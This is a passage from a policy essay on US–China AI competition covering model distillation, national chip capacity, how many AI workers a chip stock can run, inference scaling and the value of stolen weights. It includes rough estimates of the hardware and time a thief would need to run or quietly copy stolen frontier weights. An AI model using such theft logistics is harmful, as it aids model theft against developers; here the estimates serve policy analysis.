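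Fedasiuk thinks Washington exaggerates the effect of distillation. He points out that every AI laboratory uses it, including American ones that distil their own models. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company rewarded the model during training, and regards Moonshot's work on coordinating groups of AI agents as its own. He thinks stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it. He still favours sanctions for the fraud used to get access, but not for the training method. American developers may also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data.

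American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which offered a rough test of how much Chinese developers relied on it. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because the safeguards had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model, which it attributes to changes in architecture.

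If the sources are right, distillation had been helping both companies, and losing some of it delayed them. But a company behind schedule may prefer to blame American obstruction, and Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same month. The episode fits Fedasiuk's "slow, not stop" better than it fits the idea that Chinese models are mere copies.

### Why a chip shortage limits distillation too

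A distiller needs few chips of its own to collect the answers, because the teacher model runs on its developer's machines. In effect, the distiller rents its rival's inference capacity. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Anthropic's models produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens. At $30 per million tokens, twice what Moonshot charges for K3's output, they would cost about $200,000.

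Training on the answers also takes little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight per token. For a student model with 104 billion active weights, like K3, one pass over 6.8 billion tokens would take 6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (6.8 × 10⁹), or about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch estimates that the older Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than a thousand times as many.

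Most of that larger figure goes to the part of training that distillation does not replace. The student has to be a capable model before it can make much use of the teacher's answers, and building one takes a very large stock of chips for months. If the student then trains on exercises written by the teacher, it has to generate many attempts at each, which takes more chip time. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that restricting chips also restricts distillation, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) urges the government to address the link. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies concerned, but the need for chips does not depend on its motives.

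Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects defences against distillation mainly to affect interim updates, and limits on computing mainly to affect the long training runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Moonshot's own expectations are similar. The company rents much of its computing abroad, and a source told The Business Times that losing all of it to the American restrictions of November 2026 could lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more. The source added that the capacity available inside China could not make up the loss. This is one person's forecast of an extreme case, but the delay is much longer than any that has been attributed to the loss of training data.

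### Why fast spread strengthens the case for capacity

The formula *v* × *C* / *c* gives a way to compare a short lead in models with a large lead in hardware. Suppose progress in AI raises *v*, the value of a task, by 5 percent a month. A state with a four-month lead then gets about 22 percent more from each task than its rival, and one with an eight-month lead about 48 percent more. A state with ten times the hardware can do ten times as many tasks. To match that with better models alone, its rival would need a lead of nearly four years.

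The 5 percent rate is hypothetical, but the result holds at a much higher rate. At 20 percent a month, a four-month lead would roughly double the value of each task, but matching ten times the hardware would still take a lead of more than a year. So if rivals can get an equivalent model within four to eight months, the state with far more chips has the larger advantage, provided it has enough useful work for them.

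### The months before an ability spreads

This calculation assumes that an older model can do every task, only less well. When only the newest model can do a task, extra chips do not help a rival, and the state with that model has a monopoly until somebody else catches up. The new ability may be most valuable in those months. For instance, a way into an enemy's network is most useful before the enemy knows that such an attack is possible.

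An average lag is also a poor guide to the lag in any particular ability. Developers who tune their models to public benchmarks may match a rival's overall score while remaining well behind on something the benchmarks do not measure. And although rivals soon catch up with each model, the leader can stay ahead by releasing a better one first. According to Epoch's figures, closed models have kept ahead of open ones since 2023, so throughout that time there has probably been something that only the newest closed models could do.

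The leader can also extend its monopoly by delaying public release. Rivals cannot start distilling a model until they have access to its answers, and MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that they can start almost immediately after a release. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months and rivals need another four to match it, the monopoly lasts ten months. Epoch's measurement would miss the first six, because a model without public benchmark results gets no score. During those six months the developer gives up the income from selling access, a loss that only a company with other products or a government customer can easily afford.

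Whether a ten-month lead is long enough depends on what the state does with it. For a task that only has to succeed once, the state needs little besides the weights. If it wants to find and repair flaws in all of its own software before rivals gain the same ability, it has to run the model on millions of programs in that time, which requires many chips as well as the weights.

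## How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

A state needs to run many copies of a model at once to repair flaws in millions of programs within ten months. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim bases his case for capacity over weights on how many copies a state can run. He suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees" who replace remote colleagues one has never met. How many of them an economy can employ depends on its computing capacity. Heim put American capacity at roughly ten times China's, so he expected the United States to have about ten times as many virtual employees, working in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

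China produces models nearly as good as America's despite the large gap in capacity. Heim explains this by comparing chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can make the same flagship product as a competitor with ten factories, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost per unit and has no spare line for trying something new. Even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their best models, so a country with much less capacity can find enough for one important training run. But it has less left for serving users, running experiments and supporting several leading companies.

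This explains well why similar benchmark scores can hide very different capacities. The figure of ten is less well supported, because a chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six.

### From chips to workers

An AI worker, for counting purposes, is one running copy of a model that produces a continuous stream of tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. (Active weights are the ones it uses for that token.) This gives a simple estimate:

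workers = chips × operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active weights × tokens per second per worker)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful calculation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation is usually well below 100 percent.

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about half the speed that SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers. At 20 percent utilisation, the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. A model with 100 billion active weights, about as many as Kimi K3, needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a worker producing 50 tokens per second needs 10¹³ operations per second. The state can therefore run two million workers, or 20 per chip.

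An AI worker running nonstop at that speed would write 4.3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day each, and some Apple engineers can reportedly spend $300 a day, enough for about five million tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. So even at companies that use AI heavily, an employee keeps roughly one AI worker busy, and often much less.

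The formula leaves out memory, which is often the limit. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of the worker's context, meaning all the text it is currently taking into account. Operators reduce the amount of reading by batching, in which the chips read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for many workers. But each worker has its own context, so the chips have to read more data for every worker added.

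Epoch AI modelled these limits for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the rack's total output rose until it was serving about 870 users at once. Beyond that, adding users slowed the service for each user without raising total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reached this point at about 130 users. Epoch then adjusted its performance model to fit 111 real test runs, which suggested that systems achieve about 65 percent of their rated calculating speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed.

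The adjusted model gave a total output of 20 billion tokens per second for the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000. If each AI worker generates 50 tokens per second, the chips can run 400 million workers with the shorter input and 10 million with the longer, or more than a hundred per chip and about three per chip, respectively.

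Software agents tend to have long contexts because they keep adding the results of earlier steps. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) tested hardware on coding sessions in which requests averaged about 27,000 input tokens and some reached 131,000. For contexts of 25,000 tokens, Epoch estimates 6 billion output tokens per second, or 120 million workers. Operators can run more workers than this by storing the earlier part of a session so that the chips don't have to process it again at each step.

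The estimate varies 40-fold with context length, so it is not much use for predicting the size of a country's AI workforce. It is more useful for comparing countries, because two countries running similar models on similar tasks face the same limits, and most of the uncertainty cancels out.

### The smallest useful machine

The formula also fails for very small numbers of chips, because the weights have to fit in memory. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes at least 18 H100s. Kimi K3's file is slightly larger and needs the 20 mentioned earlier. Renting 20 H100s for a year would cost about $310,000 at the retail rate of $1.78 per chip per hour that SemiAnalysis reports.

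According to the formula, someone who stole a closed model of this size could run 400 workers on those 20 chips. But the file would leave only about 40 gigabytes of their memory free. In Epoch's model of Kimi K2.6, a context of 128,000 tokens takes roughly 4 gigabytes. If the stolen model needed about the same, the thief would have room for nine or ten workers with contexts that long.

Five more chips would make room for about a hundred AI workers, but the workers would be slow. For each round of tokens, the 25 chips would have to read nearly two terabytes of weights and contexts. They could do this about 42 times a second at their full rated memory speed, or about 13 times at the 30 percent of that speed that Epoch found. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check together, could make the workers up to three times as fast.

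A thief can therefore get between ten and a hundred workers for less than $400,000 a year, and these workers would be enough for many of the single-success tasks described earlier. Two million workers would take 100,000 chips. Renting them would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the same rate, and a supplier would probably want to know who the customer was.

### How much capacity each country has

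The newest national figures are in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In October 2026 Epoch used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips had ended up. It found that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 was in the United States, about seven times China's share of about 10 percent, which includes chips China made itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that world capacity had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch's shares to that total gives roughly 12 million for the United States and 1.7 million for China.

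Counting chips by owner gives a lower figure for China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch estimates sales from chip companies' revenue and divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' reports. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The count leaves out smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

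That omission matters a good deal, because Epoch separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China. Adding it to 5 percent of Stanford's world total brings China's share to about 9 percent, close to the customs-based figure.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI does not count these chips as smuggled, since US rules generally allow such rentals, and customs records do not show them because they are not in China. Chinese developers may therefore be able to use more than 10 percent of world capacity for as long as other countries let them rent it.

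China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same Epoch database of owners but measures in gigawatts, and puts China's share at about 11 percent instead of 5, probably because the chips Chinese companies own do less calculation per watt. Comparing the two countries by the power consumption of their data centres overstates China's computing capacity.

Older figures still circulate. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, and IAPS used these figures when it compared computing power to oil. The estimates come from a list of known clusters, so the difference between 15 percent then and 10 percent now does not prove that China's share has fallen.

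Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that puts the American advantage at roughly 11 times, but only if the United States tightens restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. The present advantage is closer to seven times, and Heim's estimate of ten is better read as a forecast of what strict controls could achieve.

### How many new chips each country makes

Stanford estimates that world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so most of the chips in use at any time are less than a year old. Annual production therefore shows where the ratio is heading.

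Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce slightly less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. That figure rises to only 6 percent at the high end of Epoch's uncertainty range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

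Epoch estimated the number of Huawei chips from Huawei's memory supply, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips the company can finish. It expects half of the 1.5 million to use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. It expects another 430,000 to use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

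The 4 percent figure also appears in McGuire's earlier forecast, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He compared the two companies' published chip plans, multiplying each chip's performance by an assumed number of units. His high case for 2026 gave Huawei 4 percent if it made two million chips, an assumption he called very aggressive. His median case assumed one million chips and gave Huawei less than 3 percent. Anthropic quotes the 4 percent without mentioning that it matches McGuire's high case, although the lower figure would have better supported its argument for tighter controls.

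Neither forecast compares the two countries as a whole. Other Chinese companies make AI chips, and China gets some of Nvidia's. In the United States, Google designs its own chips with Broadcom's help, and Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

The gap in chip production will lead to a gap in computing capacity only if export controls hold, because imports could quickly make up the difference. Just after the Trump administration agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, McGuire calculated that three million of them would give China more computing power in a year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

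Huawei is somewhat more competitive at running models than these figures suggest. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, performs less than a sixth as many 4-bit operations per second as Nvidia's B300 but has half the memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from memory. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. But half of Huawei's 2026 output is the cheaper 950PR, which has only a fifth of the B300's bandwidth. Together, all 1.5 million Huawei chips have between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's total bandwidth. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is selling the 950PR to Chinese companies specifically for inference, which makes commercial sense but hardly changes the balance between China and the United States.

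### Whether more workers mean more power

Seven times as many workers may get less than seven times as much done. Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and five of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence, while the rest of the work can be split evenly among any number of workers. Ten workers would finish in 14.5 days and a hundred in about six, so having ten times as many workers would make the project less than two and a half times as fast.

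This limit does not apply to large numbers of separate jobs, such as handling tax queries, but a country would presumably do the most valuable jobs first, so each further group of workers would add less than the one before. For now, there seems to be plenty of work for them. Epoch AI found that, by several rough measures, demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. If that continues, chip owners will not have trouble finding customers soon. But the work customers pay for does not necessarily make a state more powerful, and the American total also includes the chips that Google and Meta use to choose advertisements and recommend videos.

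People may be scarcer than chips or jobs, because somebody has to check the work. If two million AI workers each finish one task an hour and a person needs five minutes to check each task, the country needs about 167,000 people checking full time. A country with seven times as many AI workers needs nearly 1.2 million. Either country can reduce the number of checkers by checking only a sample or by using other models to check, but more mistakes will get through.

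The models still need checking because they are not yet as reliable as good employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Heim's "virtual employees" are therefore still closer to assistants, and a country's supply of competent supervisors limits how much it gains from them. The United States does not have a sevenfold advantage over China in supervisors.

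Efficiency gains could also reduce the value of the American lead. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that the chip shortage had pushed Chinese companies to develop more efficient methods. IAPS replied that if scarcity were an advantage, governments would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell the ones they had, but both are trying to get more. It also said that developers respond to better methods by training larger models and serving more people, so they never seem to have enough chips.

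That answers Villasenor's claim about scarcity only if useful work does not run out. Suppose there are ten million jobs worth giving to AI, and China can run two million workers while the United States can run 14 million. The United States can do all ten million jobs, and China can do a fifth of them. If better methods then let every chip do five times as much, both countries can do all ten million. The United States still has seven times China's capacity, but that no longer makes any difference to these jobs. A lead in capacity is therefore most valuable while there is far more useful work than AI workers to do it, which seems to be the situation now.

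Better methods could change the ratio if only one country had them. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change a chip's real performance more than tenfold, which is larger than the gap between the two countries. For now, Nvidia has the advantage in software. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Training is harder than inference to get working on Huawei chips, however, and Chinese developers who have to use those chips have a strong reason to help improve the software, so the disadvantage may shrink.

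Electricity may be the strongest point in China's favour. McGuire says that China matches or surpasses the United States in generating it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have abundant and cheap energy. Cheap power makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies partly on satellite images, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and for cooling.

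At the Horinger rate, all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts. China can supply that easily, so more power stations would not give it more AI workers until it had more chips. A power shortage in the United States could still narrow the gap by leaving American chips idle, but the United States would lose a sevenfold advantage completely only if six out of every seven of its chips had no power. Newer chips also need less power for the same work. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell.

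### AI research as a test case

A lead in chips probably matters most in AI research, because both the AI researchers and their experiments run on chips. A country with seven times the chips can have seven times as many researchers and run seven times as many experiments. In drug discovery, ten times as many AI workers could propose ten times as many compounds, but laboratories would still have to test them on cells, animals and people.

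Anthropic argues that this makes a lead in computing grow by itself, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, which let the same chips do more. The company expects each round to go faster as models take over more of the research. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped distillation, two policies that would also be good for its business.

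The record since 2023 suggests how strong this effect has been. If returns diminish so steeply that research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, a country with seven times the chips would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. If its rival learned nothing from it, the gap between them would grow by more than a year and a half every year. Instead, the best open models, many of them Chinese, are still only months behind the best closed ones.

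Either research speed grows much more slowly than the square root of computing power, or the leader's discoveries quickly reach everyone else. Anthropic favours the second explanation and blames distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Published papers and researchers who talk or change jobs must also account for some of the spread. If discoveries spread mainly in these ordinary ways, tighter chip controls would widen the gap less than Anthropic hopes.

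The past may also be a poor guide because people did most of the research. If AI workers did it, the number of researchers would depend on the number of chips. Epoch's November test suggests that the best models still can't do this work unsupervised, although a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save a researcher a lot of time.

National totals are an imperfect measure here, because laboratories do the research and no laboratory can use all of its country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, so they have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Once the leading developers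 use most of the available chips, they will be able to expand only as fast as the supply grows, and the national supply will limit their research much more directly.

China could try to make up for its smaller total by giving most of its chips to one laboratory. It has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than the world's biggest single AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 1.2 million if Horinger has 7 percent of its capacity, as Epoch estimates. But China's chips are of many types, belong to competing companies and sit in data centres far apart, so a single laboratory would find it hard to use them together. The companies that gave up chips would also have fewer left to serve their customers. As in Heim's factory comparison, China could probably run one research programme on an American scale, while the United States can run several at once and still have chips left for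 other work.

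## How longer computation per task changes the value of weights

The estimate of AI workers treated the work each copy does as fixed. A state can also run fewer copies and let each spend much more computation on its task, which often gives better results. Researchers call this inference scaling. Toby Ord argues that it makes weights less worth stealing, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model.

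A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can catch mistakes and try another approach. An operator can also run a model many times on one problem and keep the best result. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee gets to write a report. He reports in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that 100 times as much computation per problem raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 20 percent to 80 percent on a school mathematics competition, and that other models made similar gains. Extra computation can also be very expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at full effort on a set of visual puzzles. Ord says the model wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica on one puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes.

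### Exchanging training for use

More than a year before OpenAI announced o1, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much training a developer could save by running a model for longer. They compared five techniques, including sampling many answers and searching ahead in a board game, and worked out which combinations of training and use gave equal performance. Their estimates depend heavily on the task:

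| Kind of task | Extra computation per answer | Training computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special knowledge or skill | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with a chain of reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the exchange in the last row only for programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, where software can check each attempt. Developers can also make the opposite trade, using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training to cut the computation per answer about tenfold.

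A newer check, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. To score 70 percent, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. The increase in computation may be smaller, because a model with a tenth of the training usually has about a third as many weights, so each token takes about a third as much computation. Generating 14 times the tokens would then take less than five times the computation.

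In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests counting each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Running a model 10,000 times as long, or four tenfold increases, would then equal 2.8 tenfold increases in training, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform nearly as well as one trained with 10²⁷. The rule can't hold indefinitely, because many techniques reach a plateau where more computation doesn't help. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, inference can often substitute for training over a range of a few orders of magnitude.

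### Ord's argument

Ord considers a scenario in which training stops producing much better models and developers improve results by using 100 times as much computation on each task. The same chips could then do only 1 percent as many tasks as they could with an equally able model that did not need the extra computation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. In Ord's scenario, the number of copies would fall to tens of thousands.

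A thief would face the same running costs as the developer. Stealing the weights would save only the cost of training a model at the plateau. In February 2025, Ord estimated that this cost was falling about fourfold a year because of better methods and chips. Waiting two years would therefore cut the training cost about 16-fold without any theft.

Suppose a state would have to spend $1 billion to train a model and plans to spend another $1 billion running it. Stealing the weights would save half the total. If longer computation per task raises running costs 100-fold, the total becomes $101 billion and the theft would save about 1 percent.

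This arithmetic is right for a state that wants to do as many tasks as before and can pay for them. But the theft still saves $1 billion, so a state with only $2 billion to spend can put all of it into running the model instead of half. It can then do twice as many tasks as it could without the theft, the same proportional gain as when each task cost a hundredth as much.

The effect of longer computation per task depends on the number of users. With 100 times the computation per task, the amount reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for nearly 30 years of use by the 300 intelligence analysts in the earlier example, which is far longer than any model stays worth using. The same amount would run a national service with ten million users for less than eight hours. Ord's argument therefore applies to the national service but hardly at all to the analysts. Ord himself limits the argument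 in a similar way, by assuming that the thief runs the model at roughly the scale of today's leading services.

### A few valuable tasks

In the October version of his argument, Ord makes an exception for a thief who wants only a few answers, for instance about a chemical or biological weapon. Such a thief can spend heavily on each answer, so more models become good enough.

Very little hardware would be needed to answer one question a day with far more computation than usual. The 25 chips that could run about a hundred slow AI workers would produce about 112 million tokens a day. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, the chips' owner could use 100,000 times as many on a single question each day. Ord mentions that an increase of that size might lift a model to a new level of performance.

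Longer computation per task makes weights in general more dangerous, but like repeated attempts, it reduces the reason to steal the best ones, unless the free model stops improving too early and the closed one does not. That may well happen in weapons work, because thinking for longer may not supply a fact that the model never learned. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific factual knowledge from even their lowest estimate.

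Running a model longer on each task also lets a developer reach a given ability with a smaller model, which is easier to steal. If cutting training compute to a tenth cuts the number of weights to about a third, a file the size of Kimi K3's would shrink from 1.56 terabytes to about half a terabyte and fit on seven H100s instead of 20. An intruder who could copy only 10 gigabytes a day without attracting attention would need about five months to copy the larger file and about seven weeks to copy the smaller one.

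Ord also told 80,000 Hours that proliferation might get worse, because someone with plenty of computing power could take a fairly small set of weights and greatly improve the results by running the model for longer. He was unsure how much this mattered, because anyone with that much computing power could have trained their own model. That reasoning is good for a state that wants to run the model at scale but poor for someone who wants a few answers, since 112 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the roughly ten trillion that Ord gives as typical for training a GPT-4-class model.

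### When the extra computation goes into training

The extra computation described so far happens after training, each time somebody uses the model. A developer can also run its current model for a long time to produce training data for the next one. In mathematics and programming, for instance, it can generate many proofs or programs, test them and train the new model on the best. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

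The result of the calculation reverses if the hundredfold increase goes into training, a possibility Ord covers in the second half of his report but does not apply to theft. The model then costs $100 billion to train and $1 billion to run, so a thief saves 99 percent of the total.

The best example of the method is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Its neural network started with random weights. Given a position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and found better moves than the network's first guesses. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, used the improved network to guide a new search, and repeated the process over 29 million games.

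After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The weights contained much of what the search had found, so a thief who took them would not have had to repeat the training games. But without the computing power for search, the thief's program would have lost to the full version practically every time.

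Nobody has shown that language models can improve as far in this way. Ord wrote in October 2025 that laboratories had not yet done it successfully and that the process might level off quickly or work only in fields such as mathematics. If it does work, a developer could improve an unreleased model for months without outsiders knowing how good it had become, and stealing the weights would be one of the few ways for them to get its abilities.

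Developers can choose how to divide their computation between training a model and running it, and they have good reason not to let running it reach 99 percent of the total. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that has used 10²⁶ operations on each and now wants twice the output. It can run twice as many copies, or it can double the training to get a model efficient enough to do twice the work with the same running computation. Either way, the total is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A thief who stole the weights would not have to train the model, so getting the same output would take a third less computation if the developer had chosen more copies, and two thirds less if it had chosen more training.

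Ord also expects a balance. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he suggested, only as an illustration, that developers might do best to divide computation between initial training, reinforcement learning and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which the developer rewards correct solutions. With this division, a thief who stole the weights would avoid two thirds of the total computation, far more than 1 percent.

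### Whether trained models have levelled off

Ord put the plateau at about GPT-4's level in February 2025 and raised it to GPT-5's in October. Models have kept improving since, and GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the index does not adjust for what the results cost, so some of the rise could have come from longer computation.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate gains due to higher spending from other gains. They combined benchmark scores with the number of tokens each model used and the lowest price for those tokens between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast scores rose over time, both regardless of price and at a fixed price. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast when price was fixed. Higher spending accounted for much less of the progress in competition mathematics and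 software engineering, although the software figures came from only 19 models.

About half the gain on the test most affected by spending remained when spending was held constant. Some of that came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, which let buyers get more computation for the same money, but the models themselves probably kept improving too.

Ord expects a future plateau mainly because he thinks reinforcement learning now takes too much computation to scale much further. He estimated from the slopes of OpenAI's published charts that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the improvement that comes from 100 times as much inference. Scaling reinforcement learning was still worthwhile while it was a tiny part of training, because going from 1 percent to 10 percent of the computation used in initial training hardly changes the total. But in July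 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the initial training. Another tenfold increase from there would multiply total training computation by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its o1 chart, and Ord's slopes depend on a few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method gave more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. In February 2026, Ord said he expected only a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027. The progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute his forecast, but it means the plateau was still a prediction when he used it to discount the value of weights.

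### Rising and falling prices

The other half of Ord's scenario, a hundredfold rise in computation per task, looks more realistic. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks was rising threefold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. At those rates, a hundredfold increase would take between 19 months and a little over four years.

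Researchers disagree about what such increases mean. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to using more computation each time the model runs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues instead that models have begun to complete larger tasks, which take more computation just as they take a person more time. If an AI worker moves from one-hour jobs to 40-hour jobs and uses 40 times as many tokens on each, the state completes fewer jobs but gets the same amount of work. In the formula *v* × *C* / *c*, the value of a task, *v*, rises along with the computation it takes, *c*.

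That is an important correction to the claim that the same chips would do 1 percent as many tasks, but it does not explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because the questions in each benchmark stayed the same.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. The rate varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. Their estimates are lower than some earlier ones partly because they counted the cost of running the whole test, which, unlike a price per token, reflects how many tokens a model uses.

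To estimate how much of the fall came from better technology, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can offer them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure of 3.22 for GPQA Diamond, alongside a gain of about 1.3-fold a year from hardware. The 90 percent confidence interval for the 3.22 figure is 1.54 to 6.75, so the underlying trend could be much slower or faster than threefold.

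Epoch AI's reply to Ord relies on the same general trend. It gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. To score about 27 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but reaching that score still cost about a third as much. At the fastest rate of decline Epoch considers, a task that cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

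Ord told 80,000 Hours that costs would keep falling for a while but would eventually level off, perhaps while many tasks were still too expensive, and that nobody can yet tell where. Epoch accepts that progress could slow because very small models may never become good general agents. It also accepts that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained on the answers of larger ones. Both sides therefore expect costs to start high and fall substantially, and they disagree mainly about how far costs will fall.

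This dispute matters less to a thief than to an economic planner. If costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year, a hundredfold increase takes two to three years to disappear. The stolen model in the earlier example lost its advantage after six months, by which time costs would have fallen only two- or threefold. The thief would therefore pay most of the extra cost even if Epoch is right.

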